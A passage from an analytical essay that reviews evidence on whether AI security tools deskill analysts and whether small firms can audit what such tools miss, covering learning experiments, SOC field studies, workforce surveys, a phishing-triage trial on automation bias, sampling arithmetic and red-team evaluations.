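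| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so better learners may have asked better questions. The table is still evidence that AI help doesn't always prevent learning. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those with no AI. The two who scored highest let the AI write their code, much like the four who scored 39%, but then asked it questions until they understood the result.

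*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The AI users then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the others. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

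Some of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%).

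These experiments probably reflect effort more than ability. People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, but those who have just had instant answers seem less willing to struggle without them. That reluctance could matter to a firm whose AI fails during an attack, but it isn't evidence of lasting harm.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The few who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above people without AI. An assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more capable or determined to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

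To get round this problem, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, randomly varied the penalty for asking for help. They had 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated assistant, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed the correct place of one object but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People made about twice as many requests when the penalty was lower.

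Every group got faster, so the experiment is a small-scale test of never-skilling. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the group with expensive AI help and by 1.32 in the group with cheap AI help. This is the order we would expect from never-skilling, but even the largest difference, between cheap help and none, passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help was slower.

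Wu and colleagues found a somewhat clearer link between improvement and the share of time people spent thinking alone before asking for help. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. The link with thinking time is a positive correlation, and the low end of its likely range is close to zero.

These experiments lasted an hour or so at most, but some evidence suggests the effect can last longer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study of chess students, some of whom could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. Those students learned less, and the gap was still there weeks after the training ended. In interviews, students said they had known that too much help would hurt their learning, but they kept asking for it when a position got difficult.

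By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators, an older technology, improved students' mathematical skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which cites these reviews, leaves open whether AI is different. It might be, because students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, while an AI assistant can make that decision too.

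### What carries over to security

The programming trial is probably the best guide to security, since debugging and checking an AI's verdict both require someone to notice that a plausible result is wrong and explain why. If the same pattern holds, a trainee who lets AI triage every alert will be worst at the skill needed to audit it. But people probably learn less from practice in security than in programming. Anthropic thinks the group without AI probably learned debugging by running into errors and fixing them. Bad code usually crashes or gives a wrong answer within minutes, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. A novice who triaged by hand for a year with no experienced colleague might therefore learn little, and would then lose less by using AI instead.

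Missed polyps also go unnoticed, but hospitals have a rough way to tell when a doctor is missing them. Among similar patients, the share with adenomas changes little from month to month, so a doctor whose detection rate drops sharply is probably missing some. Security teams have no such baseline. If a firm's system reports half as many attacks this year as last, it may have become worse at finding them, or criminals may have switched targets. This makes deskilling in a security team harder to notice, and a study as simple as the Polish one would be nearly impossible without staged attacks.

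Unlike polyps, attackers also change their methods to avoid detection. Even if analysts regained their old ability after losing their AI, which would be consistent with the Norwegian results, that ability might be three years out of date. New attack methods give beginners more to learn each year, but they also reduce the head start of people who learned earlier, at least on the details of particular attacks.

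The assistants in these experiments were also unusually reliable. Liu and colleagues gave theirs the solutions in advance, and the assistant in the logic-puzzle experiment was never wrong. AI security tools make mistakes. Someone who catches a mistake may learn a good deal from it, but someone who knows too little to notice mistakes could learn them as facts. The experiments can't show which would happen more often.

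This evidence supports a fairly confident guess that people who hand a task over completely will learn less about it than people who do it themselves, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how much less. Nobody has shown how much less a security analyst would know after three years, and it would be a mistake to apply the 17-point gap from a quiz to a career.

### One person's skill and a firm's capability

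Every participant in these experiments had to do the task, with or without AI. But without AI, the office manager in the firm of thirty would be ordering supplies and paying wages, not learning triage by hand. The gap between 50% and 67% is therefore the wrong comparison for her, because she would score close to zero without AI. If she read the system's explanations and asked it questions, as the more successful programmers did, she might learn something. If she only pressed "approve", she would learn about as much as the programmers who handed the whole task to AI, or less, since they already knew Python.

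A firm's capability also depends on whom it hires, whom it keeps and how much time it gives them. Suppose a company with three analysts buys an AI system. Two of them leave over the next two years, and the company doesn't replace them because the AI seems to be working well. The remaining analyst is as skilled as ever, so a test of individual skill would show no deskilling, but the company can no longer cover weekends. Conversely, eight people in a team of ten could lose their skill at manual triage without much harm if the other two kept theirs and had time to check the AI's work.

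This is why some remedies from medicine don't transfer to small firms. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend working regularly with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Airline pilots also have to meet rules on recent practice. These measures preserve skills that staff already have, so the firm of thirty would first have to hire or train someone with those skills.

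Premise 1 looked most plausible for a growing company that might put off hiring its first security specialist because of AI. Experiments on learning can't show whether this happens, because it depends on budgets and managers. But Wu and colleagues found a hint about how managers might go wrong. When they predicted people's performance in the last phase from their results in the middle one, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI. A manager who sees alerts closed promptly every week could similarly overestimate the company's own ability.

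*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a reason this could also go unnoticed in statistics. Records of how people use AI at work cover millions of tasks but show only the use of existing skills, while controlled studies can measure learning but not on that scale. The paper calls this the stock-formation gap and does not treat it as proof that AI is eroding learning. Closing the gap for security would mean following similar growing companies, some with AI defences and some without, for several years. Researchers would record when each company hired its first specialist and how many staged attacks its staff could find with the AI switched off.

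## What AI does to skills in security teams

Researchers have studied security analysts who work with AI, but mostly by asking them about it or recording how they use it. None seems to have tested how well analysts work unaided before and after AI was introduced, as the Polish colonoscopy study did with doctors. The evidence on skills in security teams is therefore a lot of testimony, some related measurements, and forecasts.

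### What analysts say

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres (SOCs) in 17 organisations. All had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to rate five risks, including invented facts, leaked data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because people feared it would lead to false negatives, or missed attacks.

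This evidence is testimony, and much of it concerns things that had not yet happened. Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or anticipation. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output. One SOC manager anticipated how this could spread: people come to trust the model in daily life, then skip reviews at work because it is easier, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst at a managed provider, also speaking in anticipation, compared the loss of skill to people forgetting how to read a paper map, and expected a SOC that "raises a generation that relies on it" completely and cannot function without it.

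Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot the model's errors. If they are right, the office manager in the firm of thirty cannot audit an AI system just by reading its output carefully. Its explanations may not help much either, since one engineer observed that a model can produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers. She is therefore less likely to learn triage from the explanations, at least if nobody tells her which ones are mistaken.

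The sample limits how far these views generalise. Thurner and colleagues recruited ten participants through their own industry contacts, nine through LinkedIn and six through other participants. Participants had to have used language models, and most were in Western Europe. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the first and last interviewees had quite different models in mind. Listing over-reliance as a risk may also have made people worry about it more, although the other four risks were listed too. Everyone interviewed worked in a SOC, so nobody could describe running these tools without one.

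### What analysts do with AI

Records of actual use are more reassuring. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mainly used it to understand what they were looking at. In 31% of the queries, for example, they wanted help understanding a command, such as one an intruder might have run. According to CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, the analysts preferred evidence and context to help them make their own decisions.

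This measures what analysts asked, which is only loosely related to what they could do alone. An analyst who asks about a suspicious command in March may have learned to recognise a similar one by June, or may still ask every time. A long enough record could help show which analysts are learning, and CSIRO planned a follow-up using two years of data.

The 45 analysts also worked for a security provider, eSentire, according to SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, so they were presumably well able to judge the answers. They used ChatGPT-4, now an old model, and asked it questions one at a time. Newer AI agents can carry out the whole investigation, so an analyst can hand over much more of the work.

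*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent of this newer kind in a university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an AI companion that searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report on each alert. During the last four months, other analysts could use it if they wished. The researchers then compared its drafts with the reports six analysts filed on 108 alerts.

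The analysts used at least some of the text in the AI's draft in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. They had hardly used the tool until it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which they could check quickly. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. The analysts also had information the AI lacked. In 15 cases its draft was inconclusive about traffic that can indicate an intruder, and the analysts closed the alert because students at the university often set up such connections themselves.

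However, when analysts changed the AI's assessments, they nearly always made them less alarming. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the AI had called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Judging by the study's counts, the analysts accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert harmless. The AI may well have been right each time, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently rechecked these cases. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that analysts still overrule false positives, but almost none on whether they would catch a false negative.

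The analysts also came to rely on the companion. They used it for about 1% of the SOC's alerts in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. When it was offline, three of them asked when it would be back, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." These comments are evidence that the analysts relied on the tool, but not that they lost skills. The analyst who made the last comment also said it left more time to examine each case in depth. All six had worked in the SOC for at least six months before they got the tool, so they could presumably have gone back to triage by hand.

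The SOC's managers let only experienced analysts use the companion, to reduce the chance that someone would miss its mistakes, so the study cannot show how the tool would affect beginners. Most analysts there are students who stay for a year or two. If the managers gave the tool to everyone, the whole team could soon consist of people who had never worked without it.

A second field study suggests that expertise also improves such tools. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, spent six months with 18 security staff at a multinational company. One tool they built turned plain-language requests into log searches. It did poorly with examples from the security vendor's website, and analysts used it more after adding examples from their own investigations. The vendor's own AI search tool had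 a similar weakness because it lacked access to many of the company's logs. The firm of thirty has no past investigations to draw examples from, so it would probably be left with something like the weaker version.

### Whether AI builds skill

AI may also help newcomers learn. One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had introduced an AI training assistant, particularly for an office in India with high staff turnover, and said that "onboarding is now much faster". The assistant writes training material for each skill level and supports a system of badges that certify analysts' skills. An engineer at another provider had given junior analysts an AI system that answers questions about the SOC's many tools.

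Both reports are based on experience and include no measurements. Faster onboarding could mean that people learn more quickly, or that they need to know less before they start. The engineer was pleased that juniors now asked the AI, because this gave senior colleagues more time for important work. But juniors probably also get fewer chances to hear how a senior colleague thinks.

Better measurements come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players through a 24-hour event in which they could use an AI assistant. Among players who reported little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who reported little of either solved at most one puzzle. Experience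 with AI seems to have made up for some missing security knowledge.

But a good score does not show that a player learned much. Before the event, most players said they would want to understand the AI's code before running it. During the event, they typically reported the result of a command 23 seconds after the AI suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands after reviewing them. Their most common approach was to give the AI the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. When AI agents attempted the same puzzles alone, the best one scored enough for second place among the human teams, so a player could have done well by leaving most of the work to the AI.

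A few beginners used the assistant differently. One kept asking it for information, used the answers in the next attempt, and finished with the second-highest score among players with no experience. This resembles how some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial asked about concepts and did well on the quiz. But this is only one player, who may simply have been more persistent than the others.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice for almost a year. The novice, who was also one of the two researchers, was a computer science student with about six years' experience in IT but almost none in security. With an AI agent, she solved four of five puzzles from an Austrian competition, which put her roughly among its intermediate players. Her speed varied, and one puzzle took her seven hours, while others who had tried it reported an average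 of under two. She gave up on another after ten hours.

Afterwards she said that she could do beginner-level tasks on her own but might still need help with advanced ones. This is the most direct evidence that the knowledge stayed, but it is self-reported. Neither study gave its participants new puzzles to solve without AI some weeks later, which would have been a fairly easy way to test whether they had retained what they learned.

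Even if such a test went well, it might be weak evidence about triage, where mistakes can go unnoticed. A player in the test who submits the wrong text finds out immediately and can ask the AI what went wrong.

### Where senior analysts would come from

Security careers have usually started with routine work. ISC2's *Why this is the year roles start to re platform* (2026) describes a path from the IT help desk through junior and senior analyst posts to security architect or leader, with people learning from real incidents as they progress. AI is now taking over much of the junior analyst's work, including triage. Kam Karaji, a security director at the National Football League, told Infosecurity Magazine that triage and documentation are boring but teach people how systems behave and how attackers think.

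In May 2026, ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them who used AI at work. The training company SANS surveyed more than 900 security leaders and human resources staff, and SC Media reported the results in *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). The AI Workforce Consortium, which the technology company Cisco founded, counted job adverts in the G7 countries.

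| Finding | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced the need for entry-level roles: 56% agree; 12% say it has increased it | ISC2 | Testimony |
| AI has reduced hands-on learning at work: 37% say yes, 36% say no | ISC2 | Testimony |
| AI has reduced the need for foundational skills: 26% say yes, 62% say no | ISC2 | Testimony |
| AI-related cuts to entry-level analyst roles: 32%; no AI-related cuts to any role: 39% | SANS, in SC Media | Testimony |
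| Job adverts, October 2025 to March 2026: senior up 65%, junior up 5.9%, all up 9.5% | AI Workforce Consortium, in Infosecurity Magazine | Measurement |

The job adverts are the only measurement here, and they show junior jobs growing slowly rather than disappearing. The figures are a little odd, since senior adverts rose by 65% but all adverts by only 9.5%. Either there were very few senior adverts to begin with, or mid-level adverts fell. The adverts also cover only six months, and not every advert leads to a hire. The SANS figures don't necessarily mean layoffs, since they include hiring freezes and merged roles.

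Professionals were evenly divided on the question about hands-on learning, which is the one closest to the issue of skill. While 35% said that AI had reduced the time they spent on hands-on tasks, 32% said that it had increased it. 63% agreed that they now spent longer reviewing AI output. Reviewing could be good practice, and ISC2's article predicts that juniors will supervise models and validate their output instead of filtering alerts. But some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought only experts could do this, and the article accepts that it would make entry-level work more demanding. There may not always be time for review, either. In ISC2's survey, 24% said they were often or very often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding how it had been produced.

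ISC2 sells certificates and SANS sells courses, so both have a commercial interest in people believing they still need to learn the fundamentals. Their figures may still be right, but I would trust the advert counts more than either survey's account of a crisis.

Senior staff are already hard to find. Nearly half of those SANS surveyed said posts requiring at least ten years' experience were the hardest to fill, and more than half said such posts took six months or longer to fill on average. Cuts to junior jobs because of AI can't explain this, since anyone with ten years' experience in 2026 started by 2016. If employers train too few juniors now, the resulting shortage of senior analysts will mostly appear in the 2030s, so this year's hiring figures can't show it.

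For now, employers could hire people trained elsewhere. The SANS Institute reports that organisations are hiring experienced professionals to meet immediate needs rather than developing juniors, and that only 24% offer well-defined security career paths. Karaji expects a split between organisations that train their own people and those that struggle to find experienced staff because they stopped hiring beginners.

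This matters even to firms that have never employed an analyst. A growing company that decides, at 150 staff, to hire its first security specialist needs someone experienced, because nobody there could teach a junior. If experienced people have become scarcer and more expensive, the company will find it harder to do without its vendor, even though it has lost no skill of its own. Dependence could therefore last because other employers stopped training people, as well as because buyers fail to learn, which is the subject of Premise 1.

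### What Gartner predicts

Pete Shoard, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner, predicts in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of security operations centre (SOC) teams will experience erosion in foundational security analysis skills by 2030. The reasoning is that business leaders will push for automation to cut costs, so analysts will get less practice. The article gives no data or method for the forecast and does not define erosion. The figure may be too low if erosion includes one analyst becoming slower at reading logs, but it looks high on present evidence if erosion means that a team cannot work without AI.

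Gartner has made mixed forecasts about AI's effect on security skills. One of its predictions for 2024, reported in FutureCIO's *GenAI will collapse the skills gap by 2028, Gartner projects*, was that generative AI would remove the need for specialised education from half of entry-level security jobs. More recently, Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reported a gloomier forecast from Shoard and a colleague, who expect fewer junior roles and more reliance on senior analysts. Both forecasts could come true if AI made junior work easy enough for people with little training, who then never learned enough to become senior. They are not independent evidence, though, because both come from Gartner.

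Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* applies the argument to business in general and predicts that, by 2030, half of companies will have "irreversible" skill shortages in two or more important jobs. The word "irreversible" goes well beyond the evidence, because the Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing their AI as before they had it, and a company that lacks a skill can usually hire or train someone, even if it takes a long time.

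Shoard's article also predicts that human expertise in analysing threats and incidents will concentrate at vendors and outsourced providers. This seems more plausible than the 75% figure, because providers see more attacks than any single customer and have enough work to keep a team of analysts who can train new ones. It need not be bad for the firm of thirty, which had no expertise to lose and might get better analysts by paying a provider. However, independent testers and the growing company's first specialist, who could check the vendor's work from outside, could become harder to find because most experts would work for vendors.

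### Organisations that start with AI and no team

None of these studies follows an organisation that began with AI and no security team, partly because researchers tend to study organisations that have analysts to observe. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications on AI that sorts alerts for analysts in security operations centres (SOCs), which leaves out firms with neither analysts nor a SOC. Even within this SOC research, only a small subset of the 87 main studies used evidence from real operations, while many others relied on public test data or simulations.

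The Austrian study is therefore the closest thing to a long-term study of someone who started with AI. But that student had six years' experience in IT and spent most of a year trying to learn, with a supervisor who already knew the tool. The office manager, by contrast, has other work and bought the AI to avoid having to learn security.

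## Auditing: can the buyer tell what the system misses?

Suppose the firm of thirty switches on an AI security tool in January, and by June its dashboard shows eleven blocked emails and nothing else. The dashboard would look the same if the tool had worked well, if few criminals had targeted the firm, or if the tool had missed every serious attack. According to Premise 2, a buyer without expertise cannot tell these cases apart.

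A firm learns about false alarms from complaints, but it learns about a missed attack only when the attack does visible damage or an outsider notices it. Staff soon notice ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. But an intruder who copies the customer list may leave no sign that anyone at the firm would recognise, and one who reads the clerk's invoices may wait weeks before sending a customer new bank details. The firm therefore hears about only some of the missed attacks, and usually too late to prevent the damage.

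### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people catch the attacks an AI misses. It studied an agent that triages the suspicious emails employees report to their security team. Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, about a quarter of whom had less than a year's experience.

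The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of the 93 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, which left no real mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some. To make a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached the explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one.

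Each analyst triaged 25 emails, including one planted false negative and one planted false positive. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had called malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.
- The 59 in the "blind" group had their emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.
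- The 52 in the control group had their emails in random order and no AI.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email correctly identified earned four times as many points as a harmless one.

Analysts in the aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those in the control group, but this figure is partly calculated. The analysts went through all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had read only the emails the agent flagged as malicious and the agent had made no mistakes. The gain falls to 3.1 times if the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, and a fifth of all emails are malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from leaving the rest of the queue unread, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

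The results look different when broken down by what the agent had said about each email. The control group never saw these verdicts.

| The email was | The agent called it | Aware group judged it malicious | Control group judged it malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

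The first two rows cover almost the same emails, because Bono made the planted false negatives from the malicious ones. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts recognised 88% of these emails when the agent called them malicious, but only 54% when it called them harmless. They therefore missed 46% of the planted false negatives, compared with 17% in the control group. However, they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did and wrongly called the planted false positives malicious about as often, so they were not simply approving every verdict.

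The control group missed fewer attacks partly because it was generally more suspicious, and it also suspected 35% of the harmless emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts may have become less suspicious without becoming much worse at judging emails, which would be a reasonable response to hearing that 95% of the "harmless" verdicts were correct. That would be fairly encouraging for auditing, because a buyer can hide the verdicts from a reviewer much more easily than it can teach someone to recognise phishing.

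The trial has several weaknesses. Each analyst saw only one planted false negative, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% about 9 of 52. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. Bono planted these errors in only ten different emails, all of which the agent had correctly recognised as malicious. Emails that really fool an AI may be harder for people too, in which case both groups would do worse. The aware group also saw its planted false negative late in the queue, after the emails the agent had called malicious, while the control group could see it anywhere. The blind group's results could show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report how many planted false negatives that group missed.

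### Leaving the harmless pile unread

Bono uses the 46% miss rate to support the way Microsoft's product works. The agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that this is right because analysts mostly agree with those judgements and reading the emails takes a lot of time.

Bono's own figures suggest that reading the unflagged emails does more good than that. According to Microsoft's internal measurements, the agent catches roughly 80% of malicious emails. If analysts read only what it flags and recognise 88% of the malicious ones, they will catch about 70 of every 100 attacks. If they also read the rest and recognise 54% of the 20 attacks the agent missed, they will catch another 11. Their total would then be 81, about the same as the 79 the control group caught without AI.

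Finding the extra 11 takes a lot of work, however. The trial's timings imply that an analyst needs about two minutes per email. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, the analyst would spend about two hours on harmless-looking emails for each additional attack found. A busy security team could sensibly use those hours elsewhere, especially since the employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it.

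A team can triage well without reading every email the agent closes, but it cannot know how many attacks the agent misses unless somebody reads some of those emails. If a customer follows Bono's advice without exception, only the vendor can estimate the false negative rate. The customer could avoid this by having someone check a small random sample without first seeing the agent's verdict. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) note that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a review of research on AI that explains its recommendations.

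### How far experts follow a machine

The analysts who let planted attacks through showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, over contrary evidence. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. In security, false negatives mostly lead to errors of omission.

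In medicine, the measured rates are much lower than 46%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, and earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. More experienced people relied less on the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

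These rates are not directly comparable with Bono's. The pathologists had already judged every image by themselves, whereas Bono's analysts had no earlier answer to keep. The 7% also counts only cases in which the pathologists gave up a correct answer.

Ziadeh and Knoche give a better reason to think 46% may be too high for a real security team. They found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. The few that found bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it. Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar job, but they were looking at a stranger's email and earned more if they were fast. An analyst protecting her own employer might well be more careful. But the university analysts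 in Banstola and colleagues' study were protecting their own network, and they seem to have accepted every draft that called an alert harmless.

None of this is much comfort to the firm of thirty, because the evidence of weaker bias comes from experts. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when the software disagreed with them. The firm's office manager has every reason to care about the answer, but she has no security experience, so she would presumably follow the AI nearly every time.

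### Reviewing a sample of closed alerts

A buyer with people who can triage alerts could have them audit the AI by rechecking a random sample of the alerts it closed. In a hypothetical case, the AI closes 10,000 alerts a month and each recheck takes ten minutes. If the reviewers find no missed attacks in their sample, how many could remain among the other closed alerts?

If a share *p* of the closed alerts are really attacks, the chance that *n* random rechecks turn up none of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is the upper bound:

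(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 rechecks with no misses, the buyer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of closed alerts were attacks. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 missed attacks a month, which would be a disaster. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or ten missed attacks, the reviewers would need about 3,000 rechecks, which take 500 hours. (An exact calculation gives about 2,600, because the sample is such a large part of the month's alerts.)

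This assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they overlook a share *m* of them, the number of rechecks rises to 3/(p(1 − m)). The table uses the two miss rates from Bono's trial, although these may not hold for alerts other than phishing emails.

| Bound on attacks among closed alerts | Reviewers overlook none | Reviewers overlook 17% | Reviewers overlook 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
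| 1% (100 a month) | 300 rechecks, 50 hours | 360 rechecks, 60 hours | 560 rechecks, 93 hours |
| 0.1% (10 a month) | 3,000 rechecks, 500 hours | 3,610 rechecks, 600 hours | 5,560 rechecks, 930 hours |

Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers could therefore save over 300 hours a month at the stricter bound, if the whole gap between Bono's two groups came from seeing the verdict.

Small samples are more useful for showing that a system is bad than for showing that it is good. Bono told the aware group to expect 5% of "harmless" verdicts to be wrong. If 5% of an organisation's closed alerts were attacks, a careful reviewer who spent ten hours rechecking 60 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack.

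The AI can miss many attacks even when very few closed alerts are attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose that ten of the month's alerts were real attacks and the AI closed five of them. It would have missed half of the attacks, but they would make up only 0.05% of closed alerts. A sample of 300 closed alerts would include at least one of the five only about 14% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would still miss all five about 17% of the time. The sample also leaves out events that never raised an alert, so no reviewer would see the clerk's 3:12 sign-in if the detector gave it a low score.

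The number of rechecks needed depends on how much certainty the buyer wants, and hardly at all on the buyer's size. The thirty-person firm might have 100 closed alerts a month, so it would need three months to collect 300, even if someone there could recheck every one. A vendor with thousands of small customers could draw one sample from all their alerts and get a useful estimate for the product as a whole, but the customers would then be relying on the vendor to audit itself.

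### Hiring someone to attack

The objection to Premise 2 was that a buyer with no analyst could hire a security tester to break into its systems. The buyer then doesn't have to wait for real attacks, which are rare, because the tester knows every attack it launched and can check which ones the system reported. If the system reports all of 30 varied attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the miss rate for attacks of those kinds.

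In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two such tests, which it had run at the same time and with similar methods on a government organisation and a water utility. Both had asked to be tested. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that the testers got into several of the government organisation's computers, then reached its sensitive systems and cloud accounts. They also read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. The team had received low- and medium-severity alerts but had not responded to them.

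Here, thousands of false positives, many rated more severe, had buried the real alerts. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), defenders dismissed one real alert as false because they could not find out who owned the server it came from. The organisation also ran several security operations centres that could not see one another's information.

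At the water utility, defenders isolated the three affected computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then arranged for someone at the utility to let the testers in, and they took over the network and reached the cloud accounts. The test therefore also found weaknesses that quick detection had hidden. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis by the water industry's security information centre, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly. It does not credit a bigger budget or the number of tools.

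Both organisations were volunteers with security teams, and CISA was testing whole organisations, not AI products. Still, the government organisation probably would not have learned from its own alerts what it was missing, and it needed outsiders to show it. Test results also go out of date quickly, since a test covers only the attacks the testers chose on the days they ran them, and the vendor may update its model the following week.

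Some companies sell software that runs simulated attacks automatically, which makes the attacks easier to repeat. One of these companies, Picus, found that defences were improving but gaps in detection persisted (Underhill, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, 2026). Picus benefits when customers believe they have such gaps, so independent tests would be better evidence of how common they are.

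### Public tests of products

A firm that can't afford its own tester can read what others have found about a product. The best-known public evaluation comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that tests products by imitating the methods of real attackers. Vendors volunteer their products for testing. In the 2025 round, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks people into giving up access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group (MITRE, 2025). MITRE publishes all the results but does not rank the products.

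The number of vendors taking part fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other explanations. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that the test took a lot of vendors' time and might have become too hard. A product manager at another vendor pointed out that since 2024 MITRE had also recorded how many alerts each product raised. Before that, a product could do well on detection by flagging almost everything. An engineer at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, said the tests had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending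 heavily on publicity instead of better security.

A buyer cannot tell which of these explanations applies to its own vendor. A company that expected a poor result and one that thought the test was a waste of money would both skip it and give the same reason. This matters to small firms because many get their protection from Microsoft, which used its MITRE results in marketing as recently as December 2024.

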